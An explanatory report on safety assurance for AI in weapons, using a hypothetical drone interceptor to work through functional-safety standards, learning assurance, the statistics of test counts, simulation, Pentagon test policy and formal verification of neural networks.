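| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions | The classifier alone determines whether the warhead may fire |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network checks the interlock's receiver for signs of wear |
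| B1 | Development tool, for a function with automated decisions | A model helps to write the interlock's program |
| B2 | Development tool, for a function without automated decisions | A model helps to write a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The classifier works behind independent interlocks |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network on a separate computer sorts video after landing |

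Engineers can use Class I technology at every level under existing standards. For Class II at levels A1 to C, they must combine existing standards and additional checks into an "appropriate set of requirements". TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III at those levels. At level D the class makes no difference, because the component cannot affect safety. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning in operation.

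A team with an unacceptable combination can therefore improve its evidence, which may turn Class III into Class II, or change the design, which may move the component from A1 to C. For the interceptor, the design change is the better understood option. Each time a classifier at level C labels a crewed aircraft as a drone, the interlocks must respond, and engineers can analyse how often they fail to. But no interlock responds to a glider that has no transponder and hardly shows on radar, so the classifier is back at A1 for that glider.

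The language-model assistant is harder to classify. Level C would fit if the interceptor took its area and time limits from an independent source. If the interceptor takes them from the assistant's approved draft, the assistant writes the safety function's settings, and level C understates its role.

To decide whether the classifier belongs in Class II, the team would work through data collection, training and operation. For each stage, it would name the properties it wants, choose methods to achieve them and set acceptance criteria. In data collection, for example, the team might want good coverage of lighting conditions, count the pictures taken at each sun angle and require a minimum number for each.

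This procedure has limits. Engineers normally test the countermeasure for each hazard separately, but they cannot do so when every countermeasure is more training data for the same network. TR 5469 also contains no binding requirements, although Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts may treat a technical report as a guide to professional practice.

Ladkin also argues that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that an algorithm consults to make a prediction, which does not fit a network that steers, such as the one NASA flew on a modified F-15 to keep the aircraft controllable after the loss of control surfaces. Part of this objection may concern an earlier wording, because the passage Ladkin quotes differs from the Indian edition, which describes a model as computing its output from inputs and stored parameters.

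Some civil assumptions also fail in war. TR 5469 sometimes allows developers to omit protection against manipulated inputs when the only possible victims are the attackers. In the airfield example, the enemy manipulates the picture, but the person who may die is the pilot of a light aircraft.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 sets out requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. According to ISO/IEC, the drafting group includes AI specialists and functional-safety engineers.

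Part 1's requirements cover properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists three situations where they apply: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects an AI-controlled system, and AI as a development tool. Developers are to use Part 1 together with existing functional-safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. In a message titled *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at a German sensor maker, described the direction of the work as explaining safety management to AI developers, including requirement management, configuration management and solid proof that a concept is valid.

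The comment period on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, according to its catalogue entry. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any of the three parts by early October 2026, so the requirements may still change.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work that gives confidence in a trained model. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform predictably on data it was not trained on.

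Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, code at the bottom, and tests up the right side, each checking the stage opposite. EASA and the company Daedalean introduced a W-shaped version in 2020. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* explains the W as two Vs in a row (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, engineers at Airbus).

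The first V produces the trained model:

1. Engineers assign requirements to the learned component and define its operating domain.
2. They write requirements for the data, collect it, and divide it into separate sets for training and testing.
3. They choose a network, train it and document it.
4. They validate the requirements, which means checking that these are accurate, consistent and testable. (Machine-learning developers use "validation" for something else, a check during training that the model is converging.)
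5. They verify the data and the trained model against the requirements.

In the second V, developers install the model on the aircraft's own computer and verify it again, because the implemented model may not be numerically identical to the trained one. They might, for example, shorten the interceptor's weights from 32 bits to 8 to fit a small processor. This changes each weight slightly, so a light aircraft that scored just below the threshold for "drone" may end up above it. The failure at Dhahran also began with a rounding error. The team can run the same pictures through both versions and compare the labels, then repeat the tests with the interceptor's own camera.

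The central claim in learning assurance is that performance generalises. If *E*(test) is the error rate on the test pictures and *E*(domain) is the rate over everything the model will meet in its operating domain, the generalisation gap is

*G* = |*E*(domain) − *E*(test)|

Developers can measure *E*(test) directly, but they have to argue that *G* is small. To do so, they need test pictures that the model has not trained on and that represent the domain. If the domain is wrong or incomplete, a good test score lends that argument little support.

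EASA's guidance so far covers AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them. An interceptor that fires without a radio link goes beyond both. Military aircraft are also outside EASA's remit, and national authorities regulate them, often by adapting civil rules.

### The aviation and road-vehicle standards

A joint standard, called ARP6983 by the American body SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner EUROCAE, is to set out the detailed process. It covers supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a public comment period on a draft, starting on 1 August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but the standard had apparently not been published by early October. EUROCAE also plans companion reports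 up to mid-2027, including one on the gaps that remain for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, and includes processes for monitoring performance throughout a vehicle's life. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, consider most of its technical content useful outside the car industry. However, Nolte and colleagues note that it assumes developers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle, and that it gives no specific method for linking that analysis to the AI component. A weapon programme would have to supply that link itself. On 7 October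 2026 ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a new series, as a project for a full International Standard.

### AMLAS applied to the interceptor's classifier

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) helps to make that link because it starts from the hazards of the whole system. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of written argument. Together these form a safety case for the learned component, which becomes part of the safety case for the whole system.

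In stage 1, scoping, the team decides how much the classifier must contribute to meeting the interceptor's safety requirements. Suppose the interceptor may fire on a crewed aircraft in no more than 1 in 1,000,000 encounters, and the interlocks fail to block the warhead in 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the classifier can be wrong in up to 1 in 100 encounters, because 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001. They may not be independent, because the glider that escapes both interlocks may also look like a drone. The team would have to treat such aircraft separately or keep the interceptor on the ground when they fly.

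**Stage 2, safety requirements for the model.** The team turns this share into something it can test:

> When a crewed aircraft comes within 1,500 metres of the interceptor's camera inside the operating domain, the classifier shall label it an attack drone in no more than 1 encounter in 100. A wrong label counts as an error, however brief, if it could cause the interceptor to fire. The limit applies separately in high sun, under overcast, and with a low sun behind the aircraft. The test team shall show with 95 per cent confidence that the classifier complies, using recordings the developers have not seen.

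**Stage 3, data management.** AMLAS groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. One requirement for the classifier might read:

> The verification set shall contain recordings of at least 900 separate encounters with crewed aircraft at distances of 100 to 1,500 metres, with at least 300 in each of the three lighting conditions. In each condition, at least 100 encounters shall involve gliders or single-engine aircraft approaching head-on. Every recording shall state the aircraft type, distance, weather and position of the sun. Two people shall label it independently, and a third shall settle any disagreement. No individual aircraft in this set shall appear in the training data.

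The number 300 follows from the performance requirement. A classifier that erred in 1 encounter in 100 would get through 300 independent encounters without an error only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A single error would mean collecting more recordings. Even if the classifier gets all 100 head-on encounters right, they support only a weaker limit of about 3 errors in 100.

In **stage 4, model learning**, the developers choose a type of network, train it, and test it on their own test data. They record the reason for each choice, such as accepting more missed drones in order to get fewer false alarms about airliners.

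In **stage 5, model verification**, people other than the developers test the finished model on the verification set. If the developers could see this set, they might adjust the network until it passed, and the result would no longer show how the network handles unfamiliar aircraft.

In **stage 6, deployment**, the team installs the model in the interceptor and tests the two together. During operation, the team also checks that its assumptions still hold, for example that the interceptor still has the same camera. If a stage fails, the team goes back to an earlier one.

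AMLAS makes the reasoning from hazard to picture count visible, so an outside reviewer can challenge each step. It does not supply the numbers.

### What Airbus engineers found

De Cacqueray and colleagues applied the first V from a 2024 draft of ED-324 to two hypothetical military systems. They concentrated on requirements and architecture and reported no performance results from a trained model.

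The first system helps a tanker aircraft refuel others in flight, using a network to find an approaching F-15 or F-16 in images from the tanker's camera. All the steps of the first V could be applied to it. For example, a system requirement to work under clear and cloudy skies became a component requirement to work on sunny and cloudy mornings and afternoons. This then became a data requirement that each of these four conditions make up 25 per cent of the images in most of the sets. The chain restores some of the lost traceability, although it ends in data rather than in code, as a conventional chain would.

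The sample requirements also show that such a chain can easily miss something. One of them sorts pictures into lighting conditions by average brightness, but average brightness does not show where the sun is, and the condition that matters for the interceptor is a low sun behind the aircraft. Another requirement puts each picture in only one set, but two nearly identical frames from the same flight video could still be split between training and testing. The interceptor's data requirement therefore keeps all pictures of an aircraft in the same set.

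The second system is a surveillance drone that identifies military vehicles, infrastructure and weapons in infrared pictures and passes the results to an operator. The same steps could be applied to it, but the safety assessment assigned the target recogniser to level E, the aviation level for functions with no effect on safety. Civil aviation methods mainly cover harm from the aircraft's own failure. They leave out harm to people in a bus that a commander attacks because the network labelled it a missile launcher. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend learning assurance for such a system, for the sake of availability and mission success. Preventing mistaken attacks is a stronger reason for a weapon programme to use it, and the programme should base its level of rigour on a hazard analysis that includes them.

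The sample performance requirement has a similar weakness. It sets a minimum for mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the network finds and labels objects, averaged over all target classes. A network that scored 0.95 on vehicles, 0.95 on infrastructure and 0.50 on weapons would average 0.80 and might pass. The score also does not separate the dangerous error of labelling something civilian as a target from other errors. In the sample data requirements, 16 per cent of the pictures contain no target, but none of these has to show a civilian object that resembles a target.

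### Data and domains in war

The steps carried over to military use better than the information they depend on, which the customer may keep secret. If developers don't know where and how the customer will use the system, they may define the wrong operating domain, collect the wrong data and test against the wrong requirements. Secrecy can also leave them with few real pictures. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest generating synthetic pictures and involving the customer in training. Both help, but a simulator can only produce the aircraft, weather and camera faults that its programmers thought to include.

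Targets also change faster than in civil aviation. When the enemy introduces a new drone, the developers have to retrain the classifier and repeat certification or qualification. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect that ED-324 may need changes to allow more frequent updates, and they mention learning in operation as an option that the draft does not cover. Part of the interceptor's testing could stay the same, because new enemy drones do not change what airliners and gliders look like. The test team could rerun the same 900 encounters after every update. However, the developers must not learn which recordings failed, or they will gradually fit the network to the test.

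An enemy who can influence the operating domain does more damage to the claim that performance generalises. The overall error rate is the sum of the rates in each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs:

*E*(domain) = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*e*ₙ

Suppose the classifier mislabels crewed aircraft in 0.2 per cent of encounters in ordinary light and 8 per cent against a low sun, and that 2 per cent of encounters involve a low sun. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 8, or about 0.36 per cent. But interceptors take off only in response to an attack, so the enemy can influence the lighting by choosing when to attack. If the enemy attacks only at sunset from the west, nearly every encounter with a crewed aircraft involves a low sun, and the rate rises to about 8 per cent even though the enemy has not altered any images. The interceptor's performance requirement therefore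 sets a limit for each lighting condition instead of relying on the average.

This protects only against conditions that the team has listed. Under one of the Airbus sample requirements, the target recogniser must be robust against decoys that mimic real targets. Another requires decoys in 40 per cent of the pictures used for robustness testing. Neither limits the kinds of decoy the enemy may build, so testing on any finite set can show that the network resists the decoys in that set, but not that it resists all decoys.

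### Process and behaviour

One objection to all these methods is that they certify a process rather than a behaviour. TR 5469 gives this objection some support. It describes two ways to verify a model derived from data. Engineers can analyse the model until people understand its expected behaviour, which is generally harder, or they can judge its safety indirectly from how developers built it.

Defenders can reply that conventional software standards do the same. DO-178C sets no failure rate for a program. It prescribes activities, and regulators infer from them that the program is probably sound. Nolte and colleagues describe this inference in terms of probability: rigorous engineering gives people good reason to expect a safe system before the final tests, and the tests then confirm or refute the expectation. In symbols,

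odds after testing = odds before testing × strength of the test evidence

Suppose a safe classifier always passes a test and an unsafe one passes 1 time in 20. A pass then multiplies the odds that the classifier is safe by 20. If good engineering had already made the odds 9 to 1, they rise to 180 to 1, but if nothing was known about the engineering and the odds were even, they rise only to 20 to 1.

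The reply is sound, but it does not justify equal confidence in conventional and machine-learned software. A conventional process produces code that an independent engineer can read, and aviation has decades of service records for software developed this way. Learning assurance does not yet have either advantage, so it should raise confidence by less.

The objection is also partly wrong, because both halves of the W end with measurements of what the model does. The weak point is the required level of performance. In the Airbus examples, this is a blank called "min_mAP", which each project must fill in. Two suppliers could follow the process equally well and each show that its classifier met its requirements, even if one allowed 1 wrong label in 100 encounters and the other allowed 1 in 10.

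## How much can testing show?

Once a programme has decided what error rate it will accept, a test team has to show that the system meets it. Suppose the interceptor's developers claim that it wrongly engages a crewed aircraft in no more than 1 encounter in 10,000. The testers fit interceptors with inert warheads, have crewed aircraft fly past them, and count how often the system would have fired. Even if the count is zero, they can't conclude that the error rate is zero. They can claim a lower rate the more encounters they arrange.

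### Counting failure-free trials

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want *n* to be large enough that a system with an unacceptable rate would rarely get through. By the usual convention, "rarely" means at most 5 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 95 per cent confidence:

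(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For an upper bound of 1 wrong engagement in 10,000 encounters, the exact formula gives 29,956 encounters without a failure.

One failure does not refute the claim, but it makes the test longer. The testers have to add the chance of exactly one failure:

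(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The answer is now about 47,400 encounters. The last column below assumes 20 encounters a day and 250 test days a year.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the failure-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 6 years |
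| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 600 years |

Testers have to choose the length of the test and the permitted number of failures beforehand. If they keep testing after each failure until the results meet the requirement, a bad system gets extra chances to pass.

Good systems can also fail the test. An interceptor whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would fail the 29,956-encounter test 95 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 284,000, so the developers must build a system far better than they intend to claim.

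For systems that run continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than trials. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the scale of the strictest integrity level in IEC 61508, requires about 3 billion failure-free test hours, or some 342,000 years.

### The two papers of 1993

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that no refinement of testing would get around such numbers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined three possible ways around this problem.

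One approach was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one reanalysed experiment, the share of inputs that made a program fail fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another was to test faster than real time. The expected test time is

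*D* = *R* × *K* × *t* / *P*

where *R* is the time it takes to test one input, *K* is the number of inputs per hour in service, *t* is the length of the mission in hours and *P* is the permitted probability of failure. With ten inputs a second and no speed-up, *D* is over a million years. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, it is 1.32 years. Slow systems are therefore testable in principle, but flight controls are not slow. The interceptor's language-model assistant might be, because it drafts perhaps ten plans a day, and a computer could run thousands of requests through it overnight. Somebody must also decide whether each answer is right, however, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing it. A program can compare times and coordinates with a known answer. If an officer needs five minutes to judge whether a draft reflects the commander's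 intent, 29,956 drafts take about 2,500 hours.

The third approach was redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, independently of one another, and a voter takes the majority answer, two will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Testers also cannot establish independence for very reliable systems, because they would have to observe coincident failures that may occur only once in a thousand years.

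This objection applies to the interceptor's safety budget, which allowed the classifier 1 error in 100 encounters and the interlocks 1 failure in 10,000, for a combined rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Testing the parts separately takes about 30,000 trials, whereas testing the combination takes about 3 million. Separate testing is enough only if the failures are independent, which is doubtful for gliders.

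Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem by asking how much confidence a clean record justifies. If people begin with no particular view of a system's failure rate and then see it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A year without failure therefore gives an even chance of a second such year, and only a 9 per cent chance of ten more. Anyone who expects much better odds must have had good reason to trust the system before the test. That reason might be a sound development process or a simple design, but no one can measure either precisely enough to justify a figure such as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not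 enough to support such a figure.

Both papers claim only that these methods cannot show that software is very reliable, not that such software cannot exist. Littlewood later called the levels of reliability that science can justify "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest integrity level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

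### Independent trials, real conditions, an unchanged system

The figure of 29,956 is the best case. It holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will be used, and if the system does not change.

Independence fails most easily. At ten pictures a second, the interceptor's camera takes 29,956 pictures in 50 minutes. If they all show the same airliner, they amount to little more than one trial. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for such cases. When *n* trials come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), they contain about as much information as

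*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent trials. With 300 test days of 100 encounters each and a *ρ* of 0.1, because the light and the aircraft stay much the same all day, 30,000 encounters count as about 2,750. They support a claim of roughly 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The conditions of use are partly up to the enemy. If 2 per cent of the 30,000 encounters involved a low sun, only 600 of them say anything about that condition, and 600 failure-free trials support a claim of 1 in 200. An enemy who attacks only at sunset makes this the relevant figure. Rarer weaknesses may never show up in testing. Suppose the classifier always mislabels the airfield's transport aircraft on final approach in one particular light, which accounts for 1 encounter in 1,000,000 in an ordinary year. A random sample of 30,000 encounters would miss this with 97 per cent probability. An enemy who learned of it could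 launch drones in that light whenever a transport was due. (Methods that search for such weaknesses deliberately, or try to prove their absence, do not work by counting random trials.)

Moving to another theatre has a similar effect, even if the enemy does nothing to cause it. If the unit takes its interceptors from northern Germany to the Gulf, the classifier will have to handle dust, haze and aircraft types that were rare in the tests. The German trials are evidence of how it will perform there only to the extent that someone can argue that the differences don't matter. The Army implicitly made this kind of argument when it used the Patriot at Dhahran.

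Strictly, the count restarts at zero each time developers update the model. A classifier retrained every three months would go through 24 versions during a six-year test. Testers can reuse part of the earlier work by running each new version on the old recordings. They can reuse less of it when the classifier's output steers the drone, because the new version might have pointed the camera somewhere that nobody recorded.

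Writing on behalf of the Pentagon's chief AI office, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that the data needed for testing can exceed what anyone can feasibly collect, and that testers may therefore be unable to complete a sufficient evaluation. They propose making approval depend on continued checking, with new tests at intervals or after particular events. This catches some problems earlier, but it does not supply the missing trials before the first mission.

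### Simulation

Testers can run any number of trials in a simulator, including situations that no test range would permit, such as an airliner crossing the interceptor's path while the interceptor's radio and one of its cameras fail. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for simulating rare and dangerous conditions. It also calls for linking real equipment to simulated surroundings so that testers can explore failures safely.

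But a simulated encounter is evidence about a real one only if the two would have turned out the same way. Whenever the interceptor fails in reality, either it also fails in the simulator or the simulator gets that case wrong. Hence

*P*(real failure) ≤ *P*(simulated failure) + *P*(simulator and reality disagree)

Suppose the interceptor completes a million simulated encounters without an error, which lowers the first term to about 3 in 1,000,000. The team then stages 100 of these encounters with real aircraft and gets the same result each time. By the 3/*n* rule, the second term could still be as high as 3 in 100. By this calculation, the million simulated encounters add nothing to what the 100 real ones would show alone.

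Engineers can do better than this worst case by comparing the classifier's numerical scores instead of only its labels, or by showing from the physics of light and lenses that the simulator draws a low sun correctly. But these arguments need their own justification, and they are weakest for anything the simulator's programmers didn't think of. The manual therefore requires testers to verify, validate and accredit their simulators, paying particular attention to how faithfully they represent the system's performance and surroundings.

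Simulation is much more useful for finding faults. If the interceptor shoots down a light aircraft at sunset in simulation, the team can stage the same encounter over the test range, and a few flights will show whether the fault is real.

### What Pentagon policy asks of testers

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because this is the most mature area for operational testing. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the interceptor's classifier but not the language-model assistant.

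The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on one, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers to measure what the finished model can do. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. This set must not contain any item from the others, and it must represent real operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data. Testers must also consider whether compressing a model for a smaller processor changes its behaviour.

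Several provisions deal with the assumptions behind the arithmetic. The programme manager must define what will trigger new operational tests after fielding. The manual lists enlarging the independent test set over time as an option. Testers must support monitoring of the fielded system, including ways to detect drift in its inputs and to return to an earlier version of the model. Live-fire testing must cover techniques an enemy might use against AI, such as poisoned data and inputs that evade recognition. Testers also evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including outside the conditions in which people expect it to perform. This is close to what Holland Michel calls operational predictability.

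The manual does not specify a number of trials, a failure rate or a confidence level. Each test organisation defines what counts as adequate after assessing the risk. That is sensible for rules that cover everything from logistics software to missiles, but it means a programme can comply with 300 encounters or 30,000.

Manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks describe how to do it, according to slides by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being designed and built. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) came out in February, and a companion for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) is dated September. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for revising weapon-test policy,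 including iterative testing with digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system. The department agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five, and rejected one.

### The operational test office

The manual comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapon testing independently of the programmes. The armed services run the tests. For weapons on its oversight list, the office reviews test plans and decides on exceptions to the manual.

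In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. He justified them in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that he said slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a new limit of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

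GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes then on its list. Staff who assess individual weapons told the auditors they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Democratic critics of the cuts cite further figures from the full audit in a letter published in August by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the oversight list had previously held 265 programmes. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition.

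The staff told GAO that the cuts raise the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO's summary does not name a weapon for which this has happened. The loss of expertise matters more for AI components than for a new truck, because the manual leaves so much to judgement. Someone has to notice that 30,000 encounters came from 300 similar days, or that nobody has validated the simulator for conditions when the sun is low.

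Outsiders can also check less than before. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is plausible, but Congress and the public learned from the same reports which weapons had done badly in tests.

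### If one failure in 1,000 is enough

Weapons may not need failure rates as low as those of airliners. One failure in a billion hours suits fleets that carry passengers for millions of hours a year. An interceptor flies for minutes, and only during an attack, when keeping it on the ground could also lead to deaths. Butler and Finelli named two options, lowering the reliability requirement or no longer trying to measure reliability by experiment, and found neither very appealing. Which rate is acceptable is a separate question, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be much easier to demonstrate by testing.

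| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free trials needed | Can a test show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The interceptor wrongly engages at most 1 in 1,000 crewed aircraft it encounters | 2,995 encounters | Yes, in 150 test days |
| The same, separately in each of three lighting conditions | 8,985 encounters | Yes, in just under two years |
| The assistant writes a wrong expiry time in at most 1 of 1,000 drafts | 2,995 requests with known answers | Yes, within days |
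| At most 1 interceptor in 1,000 wrongly engages a crewed aircraft during a life of 400 encounters | About 1.2 million encounters | No, it would take 240 years |
| The interceptor errs at most once in 1,000 encounters, whatever deception the enemy invents | No defined set of trials to sample from | No |

The reply therefore works for claims about a single encounter or a single draft, in conditions that testers can list and reproduce. Such tests could also become cheaper. CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends that test-safety rules account for the different risk to human life when a system carries no crew (CNAS, 2025). That would make it easier to fly interceptors in large numbers and lose a few. The change would help less with tests for the wrong-target hazard, because those require crewed aircraft in front of the camera, or at least recordings of them.

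If an interceptor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong engagement in each encounter, its chance of at least one over 400 encounters is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent. MIL-STD-882E would class a fatal mishap with that probability over a system's life as Frequent, and the risk as High.

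## What can be proved about a neural network, and does the proof hold against an enemy?

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated region, including inputs an enemy might choose that no tester would think of. Random trials cannot do this, because there is no fixed set of deceptions to sample from. How much a proof helps against an enemy depends on the size of the region and the property proved.

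### Local robustness

An adversarial input is one that an opponent has shaped to make an AI component err. In the best-known kind, the opponent changes a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network gives it another label. Researchers try to rule this out by proving that a network is *locally robust* at a given picture. If *x* is the picture, written as a list of pixel values, and *ε* is the largest permitted change to any value, the network is locally robust at *x* when

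class(*x*′) = class(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change in any single value. If *ε* is two grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each pixel can take five values. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels then has 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions, too many to test.

A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, meaning a version of the picture within the limit that receives a different label. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that picture. If it proves that none exists, the network is robust there. It may also run out of time before it can do either.

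The search is difficult because each unit in a typical network outputs either its weighted sum or zero, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Standard methods can quickly decide whether any one combination has a solution, because each unit then follows a linear formula.

Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a network has one input *x* between 0 and 1 and the output max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and we want to prove that the output cannot reach 1.5. The first unit produces a number between 0 and 1. The second receives a number between −1 and 0, so it produces 0. The output therefore cannot exceed 1, which completes the proof without testing any value of *x*. In a larger network, the bounds get looser with each layer. When they become too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where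 a chosen unit is active and one where it is inactive, and calculates tighter bounds for each.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a method of this kind to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. As a possible replacement, they built 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

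Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot exclude errors between the tested points.

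Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with their verifier, Reluplex.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 out of time |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | All proved |
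| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and earlier advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in other specific regions | 1 for each | All proved |

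The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours of computing, and the single proof of property 6 took 50. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that had also appeared in simulations and that retraining was meant to remove. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 turned out to be acceptable, which means the engineers had not really needed that property. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they sometimes continued a turn when the intruder was already far away.

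Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points. At one point, proving robustness to input changes of up to 0.01 took six seconds, while proving it for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. At another, Reluplex proved robustness for 0.025 but found a counterexample for 0.05. They could prove robustness at all input points simultaneously only for small networks.

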